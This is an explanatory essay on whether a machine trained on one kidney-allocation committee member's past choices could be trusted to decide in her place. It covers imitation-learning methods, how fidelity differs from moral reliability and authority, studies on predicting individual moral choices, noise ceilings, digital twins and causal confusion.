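# Whether a machine trained on one person's decisions can be trusted to make moral decisions in that person's role

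## What does it mean to train a machine on one person's decisions?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns to do what a person did in the same situations, rather than to reach a goal that a programmer has stated. In *How common is imitation?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) pointed out that even object recognition systems copy human labellers, and translation systems copy human translators. A smaller line of research applies imitation learning to moral decisions, sometimes using the decisions of one person. A machine that learned how a particular doctor, judge or patient decides could in principle decide in that person's place, including when the decision is morally hard.

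Suppose a hospital has more patients who need a kidney than kidneys to give. A member of its allocation committee has chosen, several hundred times, which of two patients should receive a single available kidney. For each choice, the hospital recorded the details she saw (the patients' ages, their health, how much they drank, who depended on them) and the patient she picked. She is about to retire, and a software firm proposes giving her seat to a machine trained on these records. She is the modelled person, the human whose decisions the machine learns from and in whose place it would decide.

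The committee member is fictional, but researchers have put very similar choices to real people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) uses 14 pairs of patients, each described by age (18, 32, 55 or 90), drinking habit and number of dependents. In nine of the pairs, the patients differ in only one attribute. The other five set attributes against each other, as when the younger patient is also the heavier drinker.

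The firm's proposal also closely resembles one in Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021). They describe a transplant surgeon woken at 3 a.m. with a few minutes to decide which of his patients will get a dead donor's kidney, and they propose a machine trained on the surgeon's own judgments in hundreds of such conflicts. But they want the machine to give a second opinion and write that the doctor still has to decide, whereas the firm wants the machine to decide in the person's place.

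Her decisions are morally fraught for reasons that a machine cannot remove. A patient she passes over may die waiting. Values also conflict, because a rule that favours the young will sometimes deny a kidney to a parent of small children. And people who have thought about these decisions disagree. In the surveys that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report, the vast majority of participants said that race, religion and wealth should not influence who gets a kidney, and almost all said that urgency and time on the waiting list should. They disagreed about whether criminal records, mental health and dependents should count. Even in the simple pairs that Dickerson and colleagues used, about 17% of the human answers went against the majority's choice.

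A biopsy can show that a doctor misread a scan, and a failed transplant can show that a medical forecast was wrong, but no laboratory result settles whether two dependent children should have outweighed twenty years of age. Some answers are still worse than others, since almost anyone would agree that a member who chose by race was choosing wrongly.

### Why take a person as the model?

The obvious alternative is to program moral rules into the machine, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg find problems with each of the main candidates. A machine required to bring about the best consequences for everyone would need information about how each option affects all people in the long run. Absolute rules are easier to program, but they yield verdicts that most people reject, such as a ban on lying even to save a friend from an assassin. More flexible lists, such as the four principles of medical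 ethics (respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice), allow one principle to override another but include no rule for when it should. The hospital would have the same problem. If it programmed in "prefer the younger patient" and "prefer the patient with dependents", the machine would have no answer for the first pair of patients on whom the two rules conflicted.

Someone would have to supply the weights, and the committee member may not be able to state them. According to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, people seem better at naming the features that matter than at saying how much each should count when they conflict. Her past choices contain that information even if she can't state it.

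The basic case for training a machine on a person is that it could learn to make moral decisions without anyone first completing a moral theory. Hindocha and Badea (2021), in *Moral exemplars for the virtuous machine*, make this case for medicine. They see no easily formalised way to make such decisions, and they observe that clinicians rely on character and experience to make them. A machine could therefore learn by imitating a respected clinician, much as medical students do. The idea comes from Aristotle's virtue ethics, in which people acquire good judgement through practice and by paying attention to those who already have it. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018) also makes such exemplars central to the design of a moral machine. Alignment researchers have a further reason to copy a person, which motivates Christiano's proposed copycat agent. A machine that only copies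 a person might be expected never to do what the person would not.

One reason to train a machine on one person rather than a whole committee is that moral judgments vary a good deal between individuals. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the public about kidney allocation. The participants gave weight to different features and combined them in different ways. Ten of them treated some feature as a threshold or in another non-linear way. For example, a patient's age could count only past a certain point. If half a committee always put age first and half always put dependents first, a machine fitted to their average would follow a rule that no member holds.

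Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, favour learning from exemplars but concede that records of individual behaviour would be only as good as the individuals. They suggest that each culture might choose its exemplars democratically. But the case for copying this member still has a weak point at its start. The hospital needs some view of what good allocation looks like before it can judge that the member's record is worth copying, and it had hoped to do without one. This view may not need to be as full as a rule-writer's, since people can often recognise good judgement that they could not spell out.

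Even a good model of a person's decisions leaves open why a machine should make them. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) offers three possible reasons for leaving moral decisions to computers. A decision may have to be made faster than a human can make it, as when a car is about to crash. It may be too small to be worth a person's time, though thousands of such decisions together matter. Or it may be part of a computation that humans can't do, as in kidney exchanges, where incompatible donor and patient pairs trade kidneys in large and complicated swaps. None of these reasons fits a committee's decisions very well, so the firm would have to argue instead that its machine does not tire, forget a chart or miss a meeting.

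### Four ways to build the machine

The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which predicts the person's action directly from the situation. The engineers write the member's record as a list of examples (s, a), where s is what she saw about the two patients and a is the one she chose. They then pick a model with adjustable numbers and tune them to reduce its average error over the list. The model may be a decision tree, a neural network or a plain statistical formula; *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) compares all of these on kidney choices, with a separate model for each participant. Given a new pair of patients, the model returns the choice she would probably make, and its builders don't need to know why she would make it. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes, the method assumes that the expert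 acts optimally, so it treats a mistake she makes at the end of a long meeting as an example to follow, just like her most careful decision.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the goals behind the choices. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the two steps: learn a reward function, which is a numerical score for how good each action is by the expert's lights, and then find the behaviour that earns the highest score. For the committee member, the score u would attach to giving the kidney to a particular patient. A common formula for paired choices, the Bradley-Terry model, links scores to choices like this:

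P(she picks A over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)))

Suppose the scoring system that best fits her record adds one point for each dependent and subtracts one point for every 20 years of age. A 30-year-old patient with no dependents scores −1.5, and a 50-year-old with two dependents scores −0.5. The formula then gives a 73% chance that she picks the older patient. If their scores were equal, the chance would be 50%. As the gap between scores widens, the chance that she picks the higher-scoring patient approaches 100%.

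For a single choice between two patients, this is close to cloning, because many cloning models also score each patient. When the task changes, though, a score for each patient lets the machine rank nine candidates at once or plan a chain of exchanges, even though the member only ever compared two. But the engineers must assume something about how her choices follow from her goals, and the formula assumes that she usually picks the patient she values more. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, review decades of psychology research showing that people depart from rational choice in systematic ways. A machine that doesn't account for those departures will treat some of her shortcuts as values.

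A coarser approach describes the person by a few decision-maker attributes, which are measurable tendencies in how someone decides. Researchers developed it mainly for medical triage, including triage on the battlefield. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, use six attributes:

- protocol focus, the tendency to stick to the rules even when an exception looks sensible
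- fairness, here meaning the same treatment whatever a patient's group, identity or past actions
- risk aversion, a preference for options with less spread between best and worst outcomes
- continuing care, staying with current patients rather than switching to new ones
- moral desert, giving an advantage to patients with more moral merit
- utilitarianism, seeking the best total outcome for the group

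Hu and colleagues described each attribute at a high and a low level and put the description in a language model's instructions. The effect can be large. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents a scenario in which a car has hit both a thief and the person who tried to stop him. A language model with no target attribute treated the thief first because his injuries were worse. With the target set to high moral desert, the same model treated the other person first.

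To build the committee member's replacement this way, the firm would first estimate her profile from her record. If she regularly marks down patients whose drinking damaged their kidneys, she would score high on moral desert. The profile is easy to inspect and argue about, which is an advantage in a hospital. But two members with the same six scores would get the same machine, even if they handled particular patients differently.

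The last method gives her record to a large language model more or less whole. Engineers can put a sample of her past decisions in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, and instruct it to answer as she would. A model set up this way is often called a digital twin. Alternatively, they can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on her choices. This kind of fine-tuning is behavioural cloning applied to a model that has already learned from a vast amount of other people's writing. A language model can use case notes written in ordinary language, whereas a simple statistical model can use only coded features.

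The model's earlier training also gives it habits that the committee member does not have. Dickerson and colleagues gave several language models the same pairs of patients 60 times before any fine-tuning, and each model departed from its usual choice in only about 0.2% to 6% of its answers. Those usual choices sometimes differed from most people's. One model preferred patients with fewer dependents, while most people preferred those with more. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when given that option. Fine-tuning on a small set of human decisions brought the models closer to people in general, though they still did not match people's uncertainty. Matching one particular person is a further step. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could answer personality questionnaires as particular individuals would and found that many stayed near the population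 average. A model trained to imitate the committee member might likewise answer more like a typical person than like her.

### What "trusted" can mean

When the firm tells the hospital that it can trust the machine, the firm could be claiming any of three things. The first is fidelity, which is how often the machine decides as the member would. The second is moral reliability, which is how dependably its decisions are morally acceptable, whether or not the member would make them. The third is authority, which is the standing to make a decision that others must accept, as a patient has over their own treatment or a judge has over a case.

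Suppose first that the machine makes the same choice as the member on nearly every new pair, and that her record favours better-off patients, a pattern she never noticed. The machine reproduces this pattern, so its moral reliability is poor even though its fidelity is excellent. The hospital's rules also don't yet give it a vote.

Suppose the engineers find the pattern and remove it. The machine's decisions are then fairer than hers, so they differ from hers more often. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose something similar for their surgeon. Their machine would predict what the surgeon would say without ignorance, confusion or bias, so its predictions would sometimes differ from what the surgeon actually says. They treat such a prediction as evidence about what is right and do not claim that it makes anything right. Such a machine might be morally reliable without faithfully copying anyone's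 actual record, but it would still have no authority of its own.

The hospital's board could also give the machine authority alone, by changing its rules so that the transplant team must carry out the machine's choices even if it matched the member no better than a coin toss and chose badly. Whether the board had any right to give her seat away is a separate question, which public acceptance bears on but does not settle. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) treats people's reactions to AI in moral decisions as judgments about whether its authority is legitimate. Of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 13 thought that AI could be useful in kidney allocation and 17 wanted caution and significant human oversight.

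The firm's brochure will probably report a single figure for fidelity, such as 90% agreement with the member on pairs that the engineers held back from training. If a hospital treats that figure as proof that the machine makes good decisions, it assumes that the member's decisions were good. Giving the machine her vote because of the figure assumes that a committee seat passes to whatever decides most like the last person who held it.

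## How accurately can a machine predict one person's moral choices?

To interpret a figure like 90%, the hospital would need to know how accurately other machines have predicted this kind of choice, and how accurately any machine could. Dickerson and colleagues ran a direct test on existing answers from 132 people. Each person had chosen between two kidney patients 40 times, with the patients described by age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The patients' details were random, and each person answered a different series of pairs.

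### Predicting twenty choices from twenty others

For each person, the researchers showed a language model 20 of the choices and asked it to predict the other 20 as if it were that person. They also ran each model without examples to measure how much the examples helped. For comparison, they fitted two much simpler programs to the same 20 choices, separately for each person. One was a decision tree, which sorts cases using up to four yes-or-no questions in a row. The other was a neural network with two small layers of 32 and 16 units.

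In one version of the test, people had to pick a patient, so a random guess would be right half the time. In the other, they could also choose to flip a coin, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. The table gives the percentage of choices each program predicted correctly.

| Program | Two options: no examples | Two options: 20 examples | With coin flip: no examples | With coin flip: 20 examples |
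|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3 | 57.5 | 45.9 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2 | 64.1 | 51.6 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5 | 64.2 | 47.2 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 57.2 | 47.5 | 44.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5 | 51.0 | 40.6 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9 | 54.4 | 48.2 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9 | 61.0 | 46.6 | 47.4 |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6 | – | 71.1 |
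| Small neural network | – | 82.4 | – | 76.1 |

Without examples, a language model has no information about the person, so its score reflects only its general tendencies about who should get a kidney. Adding 20 of the person's own choices should have raised that score, but it left average accuracy across the eight models almost unchanged in the two-option version, at 58.4% compared with 58.6% without examples. Four models improved and four got worse, and some of the changes are small enough to be due to chance.

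The small neural network learned only from the examples and reached 82%, so they contained useful information. The language models failed to use it, with the partial exception of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gained about six points in one version and seven in the other. Even with the examples, it was at least 12 points behind the decision tree. On this evidence, a firm that has the committee member's record as coded features would do better to fit a small model to it than to paste it into a prompt. The experiment didn't test case notes in ordinary language, where the result could be different.

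A separate experiment by Dickerson and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much of the 82% comes from knowing the individual. They trained several models on the pooled first 30 choices of all 132 people and tested them on everyone's last 10. These models could not tell one person from another, so they could only learn what the group tends to choose. The decision tree still scored 77.6% and the neural network 76.6%. The best of the fine-tuned language models, Qwen 3 14B, scored 76.7%, up from 58.0% before fine-tuning.

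If the committee member were like these respondents, a machine that knew nothing specific about her might predict about 77% of her choices. The neural networks fitted to individuals did about six points better, and the decision trees fitted to individuals did no better. The six-point gap is approximate because the two experiments tested different sets of choices, but it suggests that most of the accuracy on pairs like these comes from knowing what people commonly prefer. Before the hospital credits the firm's machine with having learned how this member decides, it should check how well a machine trained on other people's choices predicts hers on the same pairs.

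### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model would not score 100%, because people do not always answer the same question the same way. The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy that any model of a person can reach given this inconsistency.

Suppose the committee member has a settled choice for every pair of patients, but departs from it 10% of the time for reasons the record could not reveal, such as tiredness or misreading a line. If the hospital shows her the same pair twice, she makes her settled choice both times with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. She departs from it both times with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and because there are only two patients, this also means choosing the same one twice. She therefore agrees with herself 82% of the time.

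A perfect model of her settled choices does better than that. It is right whenever she sticks to them, which is 90% of the time. No model can beat 90%, because nothing about the two patients indicates when she will depart from her settled choice.

Retest agreement and the ceiling are easy to confuse. A hospital that retested the member and found 82% agreement might conclude that a machine's score of 88% could not be legitimate, even though it would be below the 90% ceiling. On the assumptions of this example, a retest agreement of r gives a ceiling of (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2, which is 0.9 for r = 0.82. A machine that copied her lapses too, by departing from her settled choice at random 10% of the time, would match her only 82% of the time. It would imitate her more closely than a machine that always made her settled choice, but score lower.

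Real people answer some questions more consistently than others. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) found this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by repeatedly asking people the same questions about which patient should get a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed the answers of 52 people over as many as ten sessions in two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, and six of them came back twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

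Three of the repeated questions were easy, with over 99% of all answers favouring the same patient. On these, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three questions that divided people, they gave it only 86% to 88% of the time. These figures measure how often an answer matched the person's more common choice, so they correspond to the 90% in the worked case, not the 82%. On the divisive questions, some individuals gave their usual answer only 50% of the time, the same as a coin toss, while others gave it 100% of the time. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six questions.

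Carelessness does not seem to explain much of this. A pop-up asked people to confirm each choice, and on the repeated questions they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one divisive question. The closeness of the decision predicted switching better. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. On the divisive questions, people whose scores for the two patients were closer together were more likely to switch.

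The same study shows how inconsistency affects a machine trained on the answers. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% to 83% of pairs, depending on the type of model. Some of that disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted models to simulated answers that always followed a fixed rule, and those models agreed on about 89% of pairs. Models of two different people agreed on 73% to 78%. A machine trained on the committee member's Monday answers might therefore agree with one trained on her Thursday answers only five or six percentage points more often than with one trained on a colleague's answers.

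Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people, three to five sessions and eight features per patient. People changed their answer to a repeated question around 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the pair of patients involved more trade-offs. The researchers trained a neural network on part of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the people whose answers and apparent priorities shifted most than for the steadiest people. A small language model, GPT-2, fine-tuned on everyone's answers together, made more errors than the personal models for steady and unsteady people alike.

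Some of this instability may be people changing their minds. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, the steadiest participants relied more and more on the feature they cared about most. The researchers could not tell from the choices alone whether this was fatigue, which a machine should probably ignore, or people working out what they think, which would make their later answers the better guide. The same problem arises with the committee member's record. If she has come to care more about dependents over the years, a machine fitted to the whole record would give dependents a weight somewhere between her old view and her new one, and she may never have held that intermediate view.

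A model trained on old data can also become less accurate quickly. For the least steady group, models trained on one session generally got worse as the person answered more questions, with a clear decline in three of four comparisons. This happened over two weeks at most, while a committee member's record may cover years. But these participants were members of the public deciding hypothetical cases. Someone who has allocated real kidneys for a decade might be much steadier, but we can't tell from either study.

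We can't calculate how close the small neural network's 82% came to the ceiling for the 132 respondents, because each of them answered 40 different pairs and no pair was repeated. If their answers were as stable as those Boerstler and colleagues studied, the ceiling could be nearly 100% on easy pairs and under 90% on divisive ones. The network probably had some room to improve, but less than the 18 percentage points between its score and 100%.

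### Does knowing more about the person help?

The language models in the kidney test saw only 20 choices, which may have been too few. Studies of digital twins give a model far more information about each person, though most test survey answers rather than moral choices. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. They reported 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

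That 85% is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers, as Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. This ratio makes some allowance for human inconsistency, but it can exceed 100%. In the worked case above, a perfect model of the member's settled choices would score 0.90 / 0.82, or about 110%. Peng and colleagues also point out that the data are not public, and that the result is hard to judge without knowing how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions.

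Peng and colleagues then ran a much broader test, using digital twins of people who had each answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. Across 19 new studies, they compared the answers of 1,784 of these people with those of their twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article.

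In this study, accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.833. A near miss gets most of the credit, so even random answers scored 0.629. The twins scored 0.748. Twins built from only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and political party, scored 0.746, and the difference was not statistically significant. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734. These scores can't be compared with the percentages in the kidney test, where each prediction is either right or wrong.

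The extra information did improve one measure, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who answer higher than others have twins that do the same. Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 for the full twins and 0.145 for the demographic ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Correlation can improve even when accuracy doesn't. For example, if two people with similar backgrounds answer 2 and 4, their demographic twins might both answer 3, while their full twins might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

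A model can achieve a high average accuracy without capturing what is particular to each person. Most people's answers lie fairly near the middle of the range, so a model that always gives a typical answer will rarely be far off. The twins in this study tended towards typical answers. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they were supposed to represent.

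*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* shows which people a model predicts badly when its answers stay near the average. Models answered a personality questionnaire as each of 125 Facebook users would, based on the user's posts. On openness to experience, measured from 1 to 5, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 points on average, while random draws from the general population's scores were off by 0.68. But GPT-4 was off by about 1.1 points for the least open quarter of users and only 0.2 for the most open quarter. Another model, Gemma, was off by just 0.47 on average without reading any posts, so its low error can't have come from knowing the users.

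Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found something similar to the personality-score results in a choice with moral weight. They built twins from the same set of 500-question records and gave them a vaccine scenario in which people often show omission bias, a preference for harm that comes from doing nothing over harm that comes from acting. Roughly 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused in the five models for which the paper gives figures. Twins that almost never refuse are wrong about nearly everyone who refuses, even though they can be right about many of the people who accept.

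### Would a stronger model do better?

Language models have improved quickly, and many of the ones in these studies are old, so a poor result here is weak evidence about what later models can do. The newest of the eight models in the individual kidney test was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questionnaire study used GPT-4 and three small open models (Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B).

Two of the studies tried newer models. Peng and colleagues got their main results with GPT-4.1, then tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the twins' data. None beat GPT-4.1 overall. GPT-4.1's best correlation was 0.232, with the randomness in its answers set to zero. Zhang and Ma found that the accuracy of six models across 17 decision tasks ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. An early version of DeepSeek V3 scored highest, ahead of the more recent DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Most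 correlations on single questions were below 0.30.

There are some signs of progress, however. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 known biases in human judgement, while the other five models reproduced between five and seven. Reproducing these biases matters for imitation because a model that reasons more correctly than the person will mispredict the person's mistakes. In the kidney test, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most from the examples. These studies don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do with 20 kidney choices. A stronger model might well find the pattern that the small neural network found, but the same noise ceiling would still limit its accuracy, and a firm would need to show that the model's score came from the member's own record.

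The kind of information may matter more than the amount. When Zhang and Ma used twins to predict people's answers to personality questions, using only the most relevant facts about each person worked nearly as well as using all the available facts. For the committee member, a few hundred past allocations would probably be more useful than a long interview about her life.

### Why the errors gather in the hard cases

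Suppose the firm tested its machine on 200 pairs that it had held back. In 160 of them, one patient had the stronger claim on almost every count, and the machine matched the member on 158. In the other 40, some considerations favored one patient and some favored the other, and the machine matched her on 22. The firm could truthfully report 90% accuracy in its brochure (180 out of 200), even though the machine scored only 55% on the hard pairs, where guessing would score about 50%.

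These numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to expect such a pattern. People are less consistent on close decisions, as the retest studies found, which limits how accurately a machine can predict them. Small errors in a model also matter more when the decision is close. In the earlier example, the member's scoring system adds one point for each dependent and subtracts one for every 20 years of age. She slightly favours a 45-year-old with one dependent, who scores −1.25, over a 30-year-old with none, who scores −1.5. If the machine underestimates the value of a dependent as 0.7 points, it gives the older patient −1.55 and picks the younger one. The same mistake doesn't change the choice between a 30-year-old with two dependents and a 70-year-old with none, because the younger patient still wins by more than three points.

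Language models seem to have trouble with hard cases even when the target is the majority's choice. Dickerson and colleagues gave several models questions from the study by Boerstler and colleagues. The models closely matched people on the easy questions, but on several of the divisive questions, most models favoured the patient whom only a minority of people had chosen. More than 60% of the fine-tuned models' coin flips came on pairs where the person had picked a patient, and the models did not flip on more than three-quarters of the pairs where the person had wanted to.

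Retesting the member on the 40 hard pairs could show the hospital whether the low score comes from the machine's errors or from her own inconsistency. If she is about as steady as Boerstler's participants were on divisive questions, a perfect model of her settled choices would match her on about 35 of the 40. A score of 22 would then mean that the machine had not learned how she resolves conflicts. If her answers were close to random, there would be no settled judgement for the machine to copy, and 22 might be as good as any machine could do.

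Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. A test set of randomly generated patients can include many easy pairs, and the cases that reach a committee may be harder. If half of the committee's cases were hard pairs, the machine advertised as 90% accurate would match the member about 77% of the time.

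## Does choosing as the person chooses mean deciding as the person decides?

A machine could match the committee member's choice on every pair in her record and still follow a different rule from hers. Suppose the record gives each patient's age and the doctors' estimate of how many years the kidney would add to the patient's life. The first four pairs below come from the record, and the fifth is new. In each of the first four, she picked the patient listed in the last two columns.

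| Pair | Patient A | Patient B | Younger patient | Patient who gains more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age 30, gains 25 years | Age 60, gains 10 years | A | A |
| 2 | Age 55, gains 12 years | Age 40, gains 19 years | B | B |
| 3 | Age 35, gains 22 years | Age 50, gains 14 years | A | A |
| 4 | Age 70, gains 6 years | Age 45, gains 17 years | B | B |
| New | Age 28, gains 8 years | Age 52, gains 13 years | A | B |

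The 28-year-old has a serious heart condition, so the kidney would give him fewer extra years than the 52-year-old. If the member has been choosing by years gained, she picks the older patient, but a machine that learned to choose by age picks the younger one. The engineers could not have worked out which rule was hers from the four recorded pairs, or from four hundred more like them, because only a pair where the two rules lead to different choices can show which one she uses.

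A real record would probably contain some such pairs, but they are easy to overlook. Suppose age and years gained favour different patients in 8 of 400 pairs, and the member follows years gained except when she lapses, 10% of the time, as in the earlier example. A machine that follows years gained would match her on about 90% of the record, and one that follows age on about 88%. A test on 200 held-back pairs could easily miss the difference.

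### What people say about how they choose

The hospital could ask her how she decides. Keswani and colleagues did this in their kidney interviews. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee as a community member and explained their choices between patients in three pairs. Six features described each patient: expected years of life gained, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. The researchers built the first pair around features the participant had already called relevant. They took the other two from pairs on which participants in Boerstler and colleagues' study had often switched their answers.

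Participants often valued the same feature for different reasons. Eight used age as a stand-in for life expectancy, so the two rules in the table are plausible. Some gave weight to waiting time because long dialysis is dangerous, and others because they thought it fair for those who had waited longest to go first. Both reasons usually favour the same patient, but only the second clearly favours someone who has waited seven years and is doing well on dialysis. Participants also had different reasons for counting drinking against a patient. Some saw it as a sign that the patient might not look after the new kidney, while others held patients responsible for their past drinking. A patient who drank heavily but stopped ten years ago has a much better case on the first view than on the second.

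The researchers also showed participants five descriptions of how a person might decide, including going with one's gut. Many said they came closest to giving each feature a weight and adding up the results, but they could only rank the weights, not put numbers on them. When explaining particular choices, several said they ignored a feature if the difference between the patients was small. In hard cases, eight people relied on a single feature they considered decisive, while four gave each patient points.

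These habits cause trouble for the most common kind of model, a weighted sum of the features. One participant thought it mattered whether a patient had dependents but saw no difference between one and two, because the suffering would be enormous either way. A weighted sum can't represent this, since the second dependent always adds as much as the first. The engineers could record only whether a patient has any dependents, but that would be wrong for a person who counts each one. Two participants thought children mattered only if the children or the patient were young. For them, the weight on one feature depended on the value of another, which a simple sum also can't represent.

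One participant described a rule that causes a deeper problem. This person put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the patients were close on years. Suppose "close" means within five years, and consider three patients:

- Ana would gain 20 years and has no dependents.
- Ben would gain 16 years and has one dependent.
- Cara would gain 12 years and has two dependents.

The rule picks Ben over Ana and Cara over Ben, because both pairs are close and the chosen patient has more dependents. But it picks Ana over Cara, because a gap of eight years is not close. No model that gives each patient a fixed score can reproduce all three choices, because Ben would have to score higher than Ana, Cara higher than Ben, and Ana higher than Cara. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore can't reproduce them, however the engineers calculate the scores. A model that compares two patients directly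 could, but it could not rank all three consistently. It isn't obvious that a model should reproduce these choices, since the participant might call the circular pattern a mistake if someone pointed it out.

Decision trees and lists of if-then rules handle thresholds well. Keswani and colleagues doubt that they are enough, because covering every moral situation might take an unworkable number of rules, and each person would need their own set. Neural networks are more flexible, and even the small one from the 132-person experiment could approximate many of these habits, but an engineer can't easily tell from its numbers which habits it has learned.

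Once trained, none of these models revises how it chooses or requests more information. Four of the 20 participants changed their view of a feature while explaining it. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some wanted more information, which they said might change their choice. A model can represent doubt by giving each patient a 50% chance, but it would give the same output for two patients with equally strong claims as for two patients whose claims depend on a fact missing from the file. The committee member would treat those cases differently, because in the second she could telephone the ward for the missing fact.

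Interviews are also limited because people may not know why they chose as they did. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether participants' stated reasons left out other considerations. Some participants also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. The member's account of her reasoning would therefore help in choosing which models to try, but it would still need to be tested against her choices.

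### When the machine learns the wrong cue

A person might at least use the age rule in the table, but a machine can also learn from cues that played no part in the person's decision. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a machine that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The recordings show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The machine learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded driving well, because the light and the braking nearly always occur together, but on the road the machine fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is off. A machine that never saw the dashboard would drive better.

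This mistake is called causal confusion. The machine relies on something that accompanies the person's action instead of what causes it. This could also happen with the committee member's files. Suppose that staff order a final blood test for a patient as soon as the committee member chooses that patient, and that the hospital saves the files at the end of the day. The machine could learn to pick whichever patient has a blood test on order. It would predict her choices on held-back pairs almost perfectly, and might even beat the noise ceiling, because the order follows her actual choice, including any lapses. Once the machine replaced her, no one would order the test until after it had chosen, so it could no longer use the order to choose.

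Behavioural cloning estimates P(a | s), the probability that the person takes action a given that the situation s appears in the record. De Haan and colleagues argue that a machine that will act for itself needs P(a | do(s)), the probability that the person would take action a if someone stepped in and set the situation to s. The two probabilities differ for the blood test. In the recorded cases, the patient with a test on order is almost always the one she picked, but if an experimenter randomly added a test order to a patient's file, her choice would not change.

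De Haan and colleagues demonstrated the problem in two simple control tasks and three Atari games. They gave one group of machines the expert's previous action as extra information, which in the games appeared as a symbol on the screen. These machines predicted the expert actions held back from training almost perfectly, but they either needed many more examples to perform as well as machines without the extra information or never performed as well. In Pong, they had a lower prediction error but played worse. The researchers also cite an earlier driving study in a realistic video game. Machines given the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than machines without them, but they covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4.

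Their solution is to work out which features the expert's actions depend on. Each of the six features may matter or not, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets. The researchers train a single network that can act on any of these sets. To find the right set, they can ask the expert about situations in which the network's actions differ most from set to set, or they can let the network act on different sets and see which earns the highest reward.

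The second way worked better in their experiments, but a hospital couldn't use it, because no score shows whether a kidney decision was morally right. Asking the expert improved performance on the two control tasks with far fewer questions than a standard method needs, but it failed on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest it failed because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to the reward. That is less worrying for the firm, which is trying to match the member and has no separate reward to maximise. A few dozen well-chosen questions, including pairs like the fifth in the table, might teach the engineers more than hundreds of extra records.

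Later research has made the fixes easier to apply in particular settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with machines that learn to repeat the person's previous action. Because this misleading cue is known in advance, the method can work from recordings alone. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) finds misleading cues by varying the state in which a task begins, without questioning the expert. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides a feature that influences the expert, but it tests the method only on two simple control systems.

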